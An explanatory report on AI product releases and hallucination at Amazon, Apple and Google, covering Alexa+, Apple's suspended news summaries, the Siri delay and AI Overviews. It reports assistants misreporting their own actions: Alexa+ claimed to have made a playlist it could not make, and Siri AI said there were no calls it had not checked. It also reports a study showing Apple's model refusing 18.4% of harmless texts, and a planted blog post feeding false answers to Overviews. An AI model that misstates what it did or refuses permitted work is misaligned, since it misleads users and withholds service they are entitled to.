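By November 2024, slow responses worried Alexa's developers at least as much as false answers. An internal memo obtained by Del Rey described response time as "a critical issue requiring significant improvements" before launch. Testers gave the new Alexa an average satisfaction score of 4.57 out of 7, against a target of 5.5. According to the documents, Amazon also expected customers to miss old functions, a problem that, like slow responses, would have existed even without hallucination. Only about 300 third-party "skills", the equivalent of phone apps, would be ready at launch, compared with about 100,000 on the existing Alexa. In addition, 3.8 million people had Echo speakers too old to run the new version.

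Amazon's organisation also caused delays. Goldman's sources said that the music, home and shopping divisions each wanted to train the shared model on their own data, and that training it on music data could make it worse at controlling a home. They also complained of too little training data and too few of the newest chips, and said Amazon was more interested in selling AI through its cloud business. Amazon had trained the model on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Amazon denied that Alexa had a lower priority and said it had access to hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Several former workers told the Financial Times that the main difficulty was combining Alexa's predictable older software with unpredictable language models.

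These causes overlap too much to say exactly how much of the delay hallucination caused. Poor training data can make a model both less useful and less truthful, and extra checks make it slower. The evidence that hallucination mattered is strongest for the failed release review after the 2023 demonstration and the postponement of February 2025. For the autumn of 2024, the leaked documents point more to response time. Even then, Amazon's spokesperson told Del Rey that it was difficult to get language models to carry out requests reliably without hallucinating. An Amazon employee told the Financial Times that reliability was also why Google and Apple, which was rebuilding Siri in a similar way, were releasing features slowly.

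### Release in stages

Alexa+ reached customers gradually. Most of the dates below come from Amazon (2026), Dataconomy (2026) and TechRepublic's *Amazon Expands Alexa+ AI Assistant to All US Users After Yearlong Rollout*. The figure for May 2025 comes from Outlook Business' *Amazon’s Alexa+ Rolled Out to 100,000 Users, CEO Andy Jassy Reveals*.

| Date | Availability |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Early access begins in the United States |
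| May 2025 | 100,000 users |
| End of June 2025 | More than 1 million customers have access |
| January 2026 | Tens of millions can opt in |
| 4 February 2026 | Open to all US customers |
| 11 June 2026 | Open to all Canadian customers |
| End of October 2026 | Early access in 11 more countries, including the UK, Germany, India and Japan |

In October 2026 Amazon announced that "hundreds of millions of customers" were using "the new Alexa experiences" and talking to Alexa two to three times more than before. That number may include people who don't use Alexa+ at home, because Alexa for Shopping also works in Amazon's shopping app and website. *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 400 million people had used that assistant in a year. Amazon's announcement included no figure for accuracy or hallucinations.

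### Whether Amazon met its standard

Soon after the launch, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called assistants that take actions "primitive" and "inaccurate", according to Outlook Business, and said most were right only 30% to 60% of the time on multi-step tasks. He set a lower bar of 90% for Nova Act, the web-browsing software behind some Alexa+ functions. At that rate, one task in ten would still fail. None of these percentages measures Alexa+, and a failed task is not always a hallucination. TechRadar's *Alexa+ rollout hits major milestone* noted that the early version also lacked some functions Amazon had demonstrated in February.

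Reviewers found Alexa+ more capable but less dependable than the old Alexa. A New York Times review, as summarised by 9to5Mac, praised the assistant's conversation but reported trouble with basic commands. Consumer Reports considered Alexa+ much better than the old assistant, even though the new one gave the wrong day for a snowstorm.

The most detailed test came in mid-2026 from the technology reviewer David Pogue, who publishes as pogueman, in *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment*. He gave Alexa+ 135 tasks, and it got about half right. It handled calendars flawlessly and did well on general questions. Many of the failures were ordinary faults, such as blank screens or a misheard "ASAP", but others were clear hallucinations. Alexa+ directed him to menu buttons that did not exist and credited the actor Ryan Gosling with four productions he was not in. It also said it had created a playlist of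 Broadway opening numbers, then played the finale of a musical. It should have said it couldn't make the playlist, because that feature did not work with Spotify, the service he was using.

Pogue's tasks were not a random sample of what people ask. He took many from Amazon's own list of suggestions, and a problem with his Spotify account caused some of the music failures. Amazon said his experience was not typical and that it had begun fixing several of the bugs. But if only one task in 1,000 produced a hallucination, a test of 135 tasks would have about a 13% chance of finding one, and Pogue found several. A German reviewer had a different complaint in November 2026. In mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026), he wrote that he turned Alexa+ off after a week because it had spoiled what used to work well.

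Prasad never defined "close to zero", so nobody outside Amazon can show that the company broke a specific limit. But in the ordinary sense of the words, Amazon released Alexa+ widely without meeting that standard. It used early access to limit the number of people affected at first, then expanded access while reviewers were still finding invented answers.

### The Prime Video recaps

Amazon acted much faster over a smaller product. In November 2025 it began testing AI-generated recaps in the United States for a few of its own series on Prime Video, its streaming service. The software selected clips and added a spoken plot summary. In December, viewers noticed that the recap of the first season of *Fallout* placed scenes from 2077 in the 1950s, and Amazon withdrew the recaps.

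This was an intrinsic hallucination, since it contradicted the series the software was summarising. A wrong date in a recap does far less harm than a wrong address or an unlocked door, so severity alone cannot explain why Amazon withdrew the recaps and kept expanding Alexa+. Withdrawing a month-old optional feature did Amazon little harm, whereas withdrawing Alexa+ would have disrupted homes that depended on it and left the company without a competitor to ChatGPT. The recap's mistake was also easy to prove because any viewer could replay the scene, while often only one household hears a false answer from Alexa+.

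## Apple's withdrawal of AI summaries of news alerts

In June 2024, soon after Apple presented a set of AI features called Apple Intelligence, the *Washington Post* asked Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, how accurate they would be. He said he expected very high quality but "short of 100 percent", according to TechRadar's *'I would never claim that it's 100%'*. Seven months later, Apple switched off its AI summaries of news alerts after they had shown false headlines under the names of the BBC and other publishers.

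### How the phone turns several alerts into one line

A news alert is a short message, usually a headline, that an app sends to a phone. When several arrive, Apple's software groups them into one notification, and a language model condenses each into a few words. The summary appears under the publisher's name. In the first version, a small icon marked it as a summary. The feature was optional and worked only on recent iPhones and some iPads and Macs. Apple promoted it as a way to reduce interruptions.

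The model runs on the phone. According to Apple (2024), it has about 3 billion parameters, compressed to an average of 3.7 bits each. It takes up about 1.4 gigabytes instead of the 6 it would need at 16 bits per parameter. Apple added an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that specialises the model for one task, because the general model did not reliably follow the company's rules for summaries.

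*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, the company's July 2024 technical report, explains how Apple trained the adapter. A larger model on Apple's servers generated summaries of sample emails, messages and notifications. Filters removed summaries that broke length or format rules and those that the original text did not support. Apple then trained the small model on the rest.

Apple then had trained employees grade 750 summaries of each kind for readability, completeness, groundedness, style and harmfulness. A summary was "good" only if it was good in all five respects, and "poor" if it was poor in any. For notifications, 74.9% were good and 10.0% poor. The best results among three other companies' models were 60.9% good and 12.9% poor. A true but clumsy summary could also be rated poor, so the 10% is an upper limit on the share rated poor for groundedness, not a hallucination rate.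 Up to another 15% could have had milder groundedness faults. Apple may have improved the model before launch, but it knew that summer that its graders had rated one notification summary in ten poor.

Apple also acknowledged that summaries "occasionally remove important nuance". In a separate test with difficult examples, the adapter avoided amplifying sensitive content more than 99% of the time. That test covered sensitive material already in the text, so the high score gave little assurance that the model would not invent a shooting.

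### From the first complaints to the suspension

Apple Intelligence reached the UK on 11 December 2024, according to Silicon UK's *Journalism Group Calls On Apple To Remove AI Feature*. Within days, some iPhone users saw a BBC News notification that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, whom police had arrested over the murder of the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. The BBC complained to Apple, which declined to comment publicly. The BBC also reported an earlier error attributed to the *New York Times*, though it could not independently verify the screenshot showing it. The BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* describes two more errors on 3 January 2025.

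| Date and publisher | False line | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2024, *New York Times* | "Netanyahu arrested" | The International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest |
| December 2024, BBC News | "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" | Mangione was in custody and had not shot himself |
| 3 January 2025, BBC News | "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship" | Littler had won his semi-final, and the final was that evening |
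| 3 January 2025, BBC Sport | "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay" | The story was apparently about the Brazilian player Joao Lucas Reis da Silva |

The Mangione and Littler notifications each contained two accurate items alongside the false one, so readers had little reason to suspect it.

Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, had already called on Apple in December to remove the feature. Silicon Republic's *Reporters Without Borders calls for halt to Apple Intelligence news feature* quotes Vincent Berthier, who leads the group's technology desk, as saying that "facts can't be decided by a roll of the dice".

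Apple answered the BBC on 6 January, saying that the features were in beta and promising an update to make clearer when its software had written the text (*Apple to update AI tools after BBC complaint over inaccurate news alerts*, Jersey Evening Post). The BBC replied that some summaries "completely contradict" its reports. A clearer label would tell readers that software had written a false summary, but they would still see it. Alan Rusbridger, a former editor of the *Guardian*, told the BBC that the product was "clearly not ready" and that Apple should withdraw it (*Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts*, BBC).

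On 16 January, Apple disabled the summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of iOS 18.3, the iPhone's operating system. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* quotes the company calling them "temporarily unavailable" while it worked on improvements. The public version followed later that month. Apple kept the summaries for all other apps but put them in italics. iDownloadBlog's *Apple has temporarily disabled notification summaries for news and entertainment* shows a set-up screen warning that the feature "will occasionally make mistakes". A writer for 9to5Mac was puzzled that entertainment apps had lost their summaries too, since only news apps had caused trouble.

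Much of this record comes from the BBC, which both complained to Apple and was the main outlet reporting the story. Its screenshots are good evidence that the errors happened, and Apple did not dispute them, but they don't show how common such errors were. Apple has not disclosed how many users reported a faulty summary.

Hallucination explains this withdrawal better than it explains Google's delay of LaMDA or Amazon's delay of Alexa+. Apple never said outright why it acted, but slow responses or lost advertising would not explain why it switched off the category of summaries in which publishers had found false statements. Commercial pressure may have influenced the original release more than the withdrawal. Petros Iosifidis, a professor of media policy, told the BBC he could see the pressure to reach the market first, though he was judging from outside the company.

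### Why the model got supplied text wrong

Most of these errors were intrinsic hallucinations, which conflict with the text being summarised. One reason is that headlines are already compressed. A long article usually repeats its main point, so a summary can omit a word without losing the meaning, but an alert may give the decisive detail only once. If a summary omits "warrant", a report about a warrant for someone's arrest becomes a report of an arrest. Pixel Envy's *BBC Complains to Apple Over Misleading Shooting Headline* gives another example, in which an anti-vaccine lawyer became a "vaccine lawyer".

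Ambiguous wording in the original headline can also contribute to errors in a summary. *False information from Apple Intelligence*, published by heise online, pointed out that the BBC's original headline about Mangione was not known, so it is impossible to tell whether ambiguous phrasing contributed to that error.

Combining several stories creates more chances for error, as the chain of choices in Alexa+ does. If each item is right 95% of the time, all three in a notification are right only about 86% of the time. The model may also move a detail from one story to another. The published screenshots don't show whether the name Nadal came from a different alert or the model supplied it because it associates tennis more strongly with a famous player than with a lesser-known one.

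The model's small size probably contributed to the errors. Before launch, Apple found that the model on the phone tended to answer questions or follow instructions in a text instead of summarising it, while its larger server model did not. Apple added training examples to correct this. It also reported that compressing the small model reduced its quality only slightly, so the number of parameters may matter more than the compression.

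### The return in iOS 26

Apple restored the summaries for news apps in a test version of iOS 26 on 22 July 2025, about six months after suspending them, and included them in the public release later that year. According to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025), Apple said it had improved the feature to address confusion over news headlines. Apple gave no error rate that outsiders could compare with the earlier version's.

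Users now choose separately whether to allow summaries for news and entertainment, for communication and social apps, and for everything else. According to AppleInsider, only the news option carries a warning, in red, that summarising "may change the meaning" of headlines and that users should verify the information. The summaries appear in italics with a label naming Apple Intelligence. iDrop News' *AI News Summaries Return in iOS 26 Beta 4* found no other explicit warning after the set-up screen, so someone who turned the feature on months ago sees the label but not the advice to verify.

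Reporters Without Borders had demanded in January that the feature stay off until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines. Apple conceded in its warning that it had not met that condition. As with Google's Bard, users became partly responsible for catching errors.

### Independent tests in 2026

*On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), a study by the non-profit AI Forensics, tested whether Apple's model adds information that a text does not contain. The researchers wrote 900 short scenarios in which a fact could apply to either of two people. One text mentioned two clients and a positive test result without specifying whose it was, and the summary assigned the result to the gay client. The model added an unsupported link of this kind in 15% of cases, and 72% of those links followed stereotypes. Google's Gemma3-1B, which has a third as many parameters, did so in 6% of cases, so small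 size alone cannot explain the errors.

These rates do not apply to ordinary alerts, because the researchers made the texts ambiguous on purpose. The study also included 200 real BBC headlines. According to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, this part compared how summaries treated men's and women's names. This part did not count false headlines.

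*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) used more ordinary material: 310 texts that included emails, news and technical questions. Another language model judged 86.2% of the summaries by Apple's model to be grounded in the original, compared with 68.1% to 81.3% for three small models from other companies. Apple's model did best, but about one in seven of its summaries contained something the text did not support. It also refused to summarise 18.4% of the texts, all of them harmless, while the other models refused none. A second language model agreed with the first on 88% of the judgements it checked, but no person checked them.

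Both teams used the interface that Apple offers to outside developers, which gives access to the general model but not to the adapter that Apple trained for summaries. The model could make fewer errors with that adapter, so neither test measures how often summaries of live news alerts are wrong.

Apple has since built newer models. In 2026, Apple reported that graders preferred the new 3-billion-parameter model's responses on 45.6% of prompts and those of its 2025 predecessor on 23.3%. The comparison covered general text tasks, with no separate result for notification summaries.

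### The publisher's name on Apple's error

A false summary beneath the BBC's logo looks like the BBC's mistake, whereas users can at least connect a chatbot's false answer with the chatbot. The summary is also more believable because people trust the BBC. Its wording gives readers little help in spotting the error. Pandey and colleagues collected 3,019 short answers that Apple's model had given with high confidence, and tried to predict which were wrong from 15 visible features, such as length and hedging. On one measure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect sorting, a simple classifier scored 0.55. The study tested answers to questions rather than summaries, but someone glancing at a phone has much the same difficulty and may rely on the publisher's name instead.

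Publishers could not prevent the errors, because each phone generates its own summaries from the alerts it receives and no editor sees them before they appear. Two readers of the same app may therefore see different text. Willison (2024), a software developer, argued that it was irresponsible to let a language model summarise headlines without human review. Requiring that review would have meant either abandoning phone-generated summaries or having publishers supply approved short versions.

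This division of harm affects the decision to release. Suppose a correct summary is worth 1 point to Apple, while a wrong one harms Apple by 1 point and the publisher by 8. If Apple considered only its own loss, then by the rule c/(1 + c) it would release the feature once summaries were more than 50% likely to be right. Including the publisher's loss raises the total loss to 9 and the threshold to 90%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a firm can release a feature too early when most of the damage falls on someone else's reputation.

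The false alerts appeared under the BBC's name, but the BBC's complaint shifted some of the reputational damage to Apple by publicising them as a fault in Apple's product. Apple, which seldom responds to criticism, withdrew the news summaries within six weeks of their UK launch, two months before it postponed its new version of Siri. It kept the summaries of personal and work messages. A false summary of a friend's message also appears under the friend's name, but usually only one person sees it, and the friend can't publicise the mistake as widely as a news organisation can.

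## Apple's delay of the new Siri, 2024 to 2026

On 7 March 2025, seven weeks after switching off its news summaries, Apple indefinitely postponed a new version of its voice assistant, Siri, that it had already advertised on television. Apple released a rebuilt Siri to the public as an optional beta on 14 September 2026. Its executives attributed the delay to poor quality, which includes more than hallucination, and one of them gave staff a figure measuring that quality.

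### What Apple announced in June 2024

Apple presented the new Siri at WWDC, its annual developers' conference, in June 2024. The assistant would search a user's own messages, emails and photos, take account of what was on the screen, and control apps more precisely. Axios' *Delays cast a cloud over Apple Intelligence* describes a demonstration in which Siri answered "when does my mom's flight land?" by combining information from several apps. When the iPhone 16 went on sale that September, Apple made these features a main selling point, although they were not ready.

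Accounts differ on how much of the software existed in June. Bloomberg reported that Apple had shown a video mock-up and had only a barely working prototype (*Apple’s Siri chief calls AI delays ugly and embarrassing, promises fixes*, republished by The Edge Malaysia, 2025). A year after the demonstration, Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said that "we were filming real working software" (*Apple Says Personalized Siri Features Shown at WWDC Last Year Were 'Real'*, 2025). Both accounts could be true, because a filmed demonstration needs to succeed only once. If a feature works two times in three and the crew films five attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.6%.

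### The internal success rate

By February 2025, Apple was struggling with bugs and had moved the release from April to May. Federighi then told other senior executives that the features weren't working as advertised, and Apple postponed them. The following week Robby Walker, the senior director in charge of Siri, explained the decision at a staff meeting. According to people with knowledge of the meeting, he cited quality and said the technology worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time.

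Willison (2025), in *Apple’s Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes*, called such failure rates unacceptable in a consumer product. He guessed that small models running on a phone made reliable results harder to achieve. Walker told his staff that competitors might have launched features "in this state or worse". Amazon opened Alexa+ to its first customers the same month, and it later failed about half of Pogue's tasks, though Apple had tested different tasks.

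Bloomberg's sources did not specify which requests Apple had tested or what counted as working properly, but the figure still helps in judging the decision. By the rule c/(1 + c), a feature that works 80% of the time is worth releasing only if a failure does less than four times as much harm as a success does good. If it works two-thirds of the time, a failure must do less than twice as much. The tasks Walker demonstrated differ widely in how much harm a failure would do. Siri found his driving licence number and photos of a particular child, and it also put content into an email and added the recipients. Failing to find a photo wastes a few seconds, but adding the wrong recipient could expose private information.

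The length of the delay depended on Apple's other priorities as well as on quality. Walker said other projects had become more urgent than the postponed features, and that he could not promise a release even in the following year's software.

### How failures accumulate over several steps

Many of the requests Apple wanted Siri to handle require several actions in sequence. Apple's example from September 2026, reprinted in MacDailyNews' *Apple's Siri AI, a profoundly more capable and personal assistant* (2026), begins with a user asking what a relative suggested doing during a visit. Siri has to find the message in which the relative proposed baking a family recipe, find the recipe in an old email, pick out the ingredients and add them to a shopping list.

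If each step works with probability p and steps fail independently, a request with n steps works with probability pⁿ. The table shows pⁿ for both ends of Walker's range.

| Steps in the request | Success if each step works two-thirds of the time | Success if each step works 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 80% |
| 2 | 44% | 64% |
| 3 | 30% | 51% |
| 4 | 20% | 41% |

If Walker's figure described single steps, the recipe request would fail more often than it worked. He may instead have meant whole requests. If so, and if a typical request had four steps, each step already worked about 90% to 95% of the time. For 99% of such requests to succeed, each step would have to work about 99.75% of the time, and so fail 20 to 40 times less often.

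The table assumes that steps fail independently, which is a simplification. A confusingly written email may make Siri fail both to find the recipe and to pick out the ingredients. When failures cluster in the same requests, more requests succeed overall than the table suggests. If all the steps in a request always succeeded or failed together, a long request would work as often as a single step.

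### Two architectures

At WWDC in June 2025, Federighi said the work "needed more time to reach our high-quality bar" (Fortune, 2025). He gave a fuller explanation to Ulanoff (2025) in *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence*. Apple had planned two versions of the underlying design, and the 2024 videos showed the first, V1. It used an on-device index that finds items by meaning, and "app intents", which are actions that apps make available to Siri. Apple expected to release V1 by December 2024 or, failing that, in the spring.

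Engineers spent months making V1 work with more apps and improving its searches, but Federighi said its limitations kept it below the quality customers expected. He described V1 as "sort of half" of V2, which would extend the same design across all of Siri. He did not give a technical reason why the partial version fell short. One likely problem is that a system that mixes old and new software must first decide which part should handle each request, and this extra step can fail. Amazon's developers had similar trouble combining Alexa's older software with language models.

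Mike Rockwell, who took over the Siri team in 2025, gave his own account of the delay a year later in 9to5Mac's *Apple explains why Siri's major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*. He said Apple had built a first version that gave the original Siri tool calling, which lets a language model issue commands to other software. He said "we had it working", but that it did not deliver "the vision and the experience" Apple wanted. That reason covers more than accuracy, since the rebuilt Siri also has its own app, understands images and works in much the same way across Apple's devices. A perfectly reliable first version might still have lacked these features.

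The two executives also differ on how much of the first version Apple discarded. Federighi said V2 was not a fresh start, whereas Rockwell said the team "tore it to the ground", a phrase TechRadar's *‘We tore it to the ground’* (2026) also reports from the talk. Both men were promoting Apple's next product to journalists. Walker was speaking privately to employees who had used the software, so his remarks are better evidence than theirs that the first version was too unreliable to release.

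### The agreement with Google

In January 2026 Apple agreed to use Google's AI in its products, according to Fortune (2026). Reports differ on what Google supplied. Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) says Apple used Google's Gemini models to train the models behind the new assistant, now called Siri AI. The Next Web's *Apple finally ships its AI do-over* (2026) describes a custom Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters that answers some requests itself. That model would be about 400 times the size of the on-device model that wrote Apple's news summaries.

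Apple's announcement of the new assistant mentions only Apple's own models, which run on the device and on Apple's servers. Apple executives told reporters that these models contain none of Google's Gemini assistant. Engadget's account is consistent with that statement, since one model can be trained on another's answers without containing any part of it, but The Next Web's account is less consistent with it.

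A larger model should help with some of the earlier failures, since Apple's server model had already avoided some of the mistakes its small model made in summaries. But Gemini's scores on hallucination tests do not measure how often Siri AI hallucinates, because Siri AI's answers also depend on how well Apple's software searches the user's own data.

### Quality and invented answers

Walker, Federighi and Rockwell cited quality, reliability and customers' expectations when they explained the delay, and didn't mention invented answers. A feature can fail without hallucinating. Siri would be abstaining if it replied that it couldn't find the mother's flight, and taking a faulty action if it opened the wrong app. It would be hallucinating only if it stated a false landing time as fact.

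Some of the failures behind Walker's figure were probably of this last kind, because the features used a language model to answer questions about personal data, and such models sometimes misread what they retrieve. Users would also find these false answers hard to notice, since people usually ask when a flight lands because they don't know. But no published breakdown separates invented answers from searches that found nothing or commands that did not run. An article from the Wisconsin School of Business reasonably links the delay to the suspended news summaries as two signs of Apple's difficulty with newer AI, but this comparison comes from outside Apple.

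General unreliability therefore explains the March 2025 postponement better than hallucination does. A Siri that never gave made-up information would still have been unfit for release if it failed to carry out one request in five.

### Passing questions to ChatGPT

While Apple held back the personal features, it released an integration that let Siri pass questions to ChatGPT for open-ended answers, after asking the user's permission. Axios counted this integration among the "nice-to-have" features Apple had delivered by March 2025.

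Asking users' permission told them that another company's product would answer. This did not make ChatGPT's answers more accurate, but it made a false answer more likely to damage OpenAI's reputation and less likely to damage Apple's. In the news summaries, by contrast, Apple's errors had appeared under publishers' names, so the publishers were blamed. The permission step also protected privacy, because the question was leaving Apple's systems, so it is weak evidence that Apple was worried about hallucination in particular.

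Siri AI uses information from the web to answer general questions itself, such as when and where to see the next solar eclipse (Apple, 2026). A wrong date would now be Apple's own mistake, so the company has taken on a risk it previously left largely to OpenAI.

### The cost of announcing too early

Walker told his staff that the delay was especially "ugly" because Apple had shown the features before finishing them, and that its marketing department had made matters worse by promoting them. The commentator John Gruber, whom Axios quotes, thought the delay was a lesser problem. "The fiasco is that Apple pitched a story that wasn't true," he wrote. Apple withdrew the advertisements after the postponement, but they had already run for months, according to MacRumors' *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action* (2026). The US advertising industry's watchdog concluded that Apple had falsely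 suggested the new Siri was "available now".

According to CTV News, buyers also brought a class action accusing Apple of promoting capabilities that did not exist, and Apple agreed in May 2026 to settle it for $250 million. Apple admitted no wrongdoing. The Next Web reports that the settlement covers about 36 million US owners of the iPhone 16 and iPhone 15 Pro, with payments of $25 to $95 per device. Even before legal fees, $250 million would cover at most 10 million devices at $25 each, so payments in that range are possible only if most owners do not claim.

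In a separate shareholder case, the investor Eric Tucker filed a complaint in June 2025 alleging that Apple had made false statements about Siri that hurt its share price (MacTech, 2026). Apple's shares had fallen 16% in 2025 by the week of Walker's meeting, but technology shares were falling generally, so it is hard to say how much of the drop was due to Siri.

The delay also brought changes in management. Apple first sent Kim Vorrath, an executive known for rescuing troubled projects, to help John Giannandrea, its head of AI. Rockwell then took over Siri.

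Most of this damage came from promising the features early, and the delay itself seems to have hurt Apple less. In June 2026 Fortune reported that iPhone sales were strong and Apple's shares were close to record levels, although the company was widely seen as behind in AI. People buy iPhones for many reasons, so an owner disappointed in Siri could use ChatGPT on the same phone without Apple losing a sale. Google faced a greater risk in 2022, because a user who preferred ChatGPT might stop searching with Google.

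In the release rule, an early announcement raises d, the harm from each unanswered request, because customers have already paid for something they do not have. Apple's announcement made waiting worse for the company without making Siri more reliable, but Apple still waited. Releasing V1 in the spring of 2025, as promised, might have weakened the claim that the features did not exist, but it would have given customers an assistant that failed at least one time in five.

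### Release as a beta, and the exception for the EU

Federighi said in 2025 that Apple would not give another date until the new design worked well enough, and the company largely kept to this. Apple presented Siri AI on 8 June 2026 and let developers test it from that day, but promised the public only a beta "later this year". At the same event, Federighi criticised companies that "appear to be racing forward" with AI (MacRumors, *Craig Federighi Swipes at AI Rivals Who Are 'Racing Forward'*, 2026). Apple did not announce the release date, 14 September, until the week before the release.

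Apple limited the release in several of the ways open to a firm that doubts its assistant's reliability. Siri AI launched in English, and Apple added more languages on 26 October. Users have to turn it on in the settings. Some features that rely on large server models also have usage limits, according to 9to5Mac, though these control Apple's costs more than Siri's errors.

Apple left iPhones, iPads and watches in the European Union out of the Siri AI release. Its *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) blames the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that requires the largest platforms to open themselves to competitors. Apple says regulators would make it give any rival assistant direct access to users' private data, and control over other apps, as soon as Siri AI became available. Apple proposed an intermediary called Trusted System Agent that would give rival assistants access to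 the same functions, and wanted 18 months to introduce it. It says the European Commission rejected this and every other proposal.

This is one side's account of a dispute, but hallucination is unlikely to be a hidden motive. Apple offers Siri AI to EU customers on Macs and its Vision Pro headset, which it would have had little reason to do if it feared false answers in Europe. Apple's stated safety concern is also a different one, that attackers could hijack an assistant to steal passwords or alter files. In China, Apple has not released Siri AI on any device, and it cites regulatory requirements there too.

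### Reception since the beta

Early testers mostly found Siri AI far better than the old Siri. A writer for Cult of Mac (2026) repeated Apple's demonstrations with personal data in June, and nearly all of them worked as well as Apple's own examples. Viticci (2026), in *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy*, called it "a much better Siri" after a month. *The New Siri AI* rated it strong on general knowledge, solid on personal questions and competent at carrying out actions. Failures that accumulate over several steps would produce that order, but one person's impression is weak evidence. After the public release, Singh (2026), in *Siri AI beats Gemini at the thing that matters most*, preferred it to Google's assistant for everyday use because it worked better with other companies' apps.

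Testers and users have also described specific failures, only some of which were hallucinations. Techlicious and WIRED each tried a beta version, and AI Directory summarises WIRED's test. A developer reported another fault in a forum post titled *Siri AI broken*. Stinson (2026) collected complaints from users after the release in *Some iPhone Owners Say Siri AI Is Far From Intelligent Now*.

| Failure | Source | Hallucination? |
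|---|---|---|
| Answered that there was no record of a contact ever calling, despite several recent calls | Techlicious | Yes |
| Connected trees in a photo with a place about an hour away | AI Directory | Yes |
| Left items out when asked for everything remaining on a shopping list | Stinson | In effect, because the answer implied that the list was complete |
| Suggested the wrong recipient for a message | AI Directory | No, a faulty action |
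| Gave an error message when asked for the next Friday the 13th | *Siri AI broken* | No, a failure to answer |
| Did not turn on the lights | Stinson | No, a failure to act |

The missing phone calls show how a failed search can lead to a false statement. The reviewer concluded that Siri could not yet access the call history. Siri found no calls and replied that there had been none, when it should have replied that it couldn't check. The shopping list caused a similar problem, which its owner discovered only after getting home from the shop.

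These examples show that Siri AI hallucinates, but not how often. People are more likely to write about a failure than about a request that worked, and Apple's announcement included no accuracy figure to compare with Walker's two-thirds to 80%. The favourable reviews suggest that Siri AI is more reliable than the version Apple abandoned, but no published test confirms this.

Users who dislike the new assistant can return to the older version by switching Siri off, turning it on again and choosing Siri Classic. This option reduces the harm from an unreliable release, because people who depend on Siri for lights or messages can get the familiar functions back. It helps less with hallucination, since people who never notice a false answer have no reason to switch.

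Siri AI was still in beta in November 2026, with no date for a full release. That month, *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI* (Persaud, 2026) found it better than the old Siri but inconsistent, and *These Are The 5 Most Annoying Things About iOS 27* (Adorno, 2026) included it among the five. Apple is also developing an agent, software that carries out longer tasks by itself. *Apple’s AI agent may arrive too late as rivals race ahead* (Chawake, 2026) warned that the company's slow release cycle could leave it behind again. An agent's tasks have more steps than finding a recipe, so Apple would need each step to be more reliable.

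## Google's wide release of AI Overviews in search

Google opened AI Overviews to everyone in the United States in May 2024, a month before Apple announced its new Siri. A version of Google's Gemini model writes these summaries, which appear at or near the top of the search results. People had to visit Bard to use it, but Overviews appear by default. They put generated answers into search, the product whose reputation Google had wanted to protect when it held back LaMDA. *Explaining AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) reports that more than 2 billion people see them each month. Google has restricted the feature several times because of false answers but has never withdrawn it.

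### From a search to a summary

Google has published only an outline of how its software produces an Overview. The software first decides whether to show one. Google says it does so when a summary would add something to the ordinary results and when it has high confidence in the quality, but Google does not publish the criteria. To infer them, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending US searches in March and April 2026. Overviews appeared for 13.7% of all searches and 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The rate was 7.5% for politics and 26.6% for health, so Google was more cautious about some sensitive subjects than others.

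Next, the software retrieves pages from Google's index using the ranking systems behind ordinary search. The model summarises these pages, and Google displays links to sources beside the summary. Xu and colleagues found that nearly 30% of the websites that Overviews cited did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same search.

Errors can occur at any of these points, and the software may misread the search itself. *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal* (Mehta, 2026) describes a user who searched for "you mean a lot to me" and got a reply that treated the phrase as a personal message. A month earlier, Overviews had mishandled searches for words such as "ignore".

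The search behind an AI Overview may find few good pages, or a false one. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of an April 2026 *New York Times* report, gives an example. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, wrote a blog post ranking himself first in an invented hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota. A day later, Google put him at the top of a list of technology journalists known for eating hot dogs.

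The model can also misinterpret an accurate page. In another of the newspaper's examples, the query was when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. The Overview linked to the organisation's website, which lists him, but its answer was that there was no record of his induction.

Google says Overviews "generally don't 'hallucinate'" the way other products do, because they show only information that top web results support. The hot-dog answer was false but agreed with its source, which fits Google's explanation. The answer about Yo-Yo Ma doesn't fit, because it contradicted the page it cited.

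### The 2023 trial and the 2024 launch

Google first offered the feature in 2023 as Search Generative Experience, an opt-in experiment. A year later, it planned to reach hundreds of millions of Americans within a week and more than a billion people by the end of 2024, according to Search Engine Land's *Google rolls out AI Overviews in US with more countries coming soon*. 9to5Google (2024) noticed that the summaries seemed to appear less often after the launch than during the trial. Google may already have become more selective about when to show them.

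Users soon shared screenshots of absurd answers. One Overview suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza, an idea from a discussion forum. Another answered "How many rocks should I eat?" by drawing on a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. In *Some goofy results from 'AI Overviews' in Google Search*, Willison (2024) blamed the gullibility of language models, which repeat jokes as facts. He had heard that AI companies use the term "screenshot attacks" for bugs whose biggest risk is an embarrassing picture, and he thought such bugs were a significant threat to Google's reputation.

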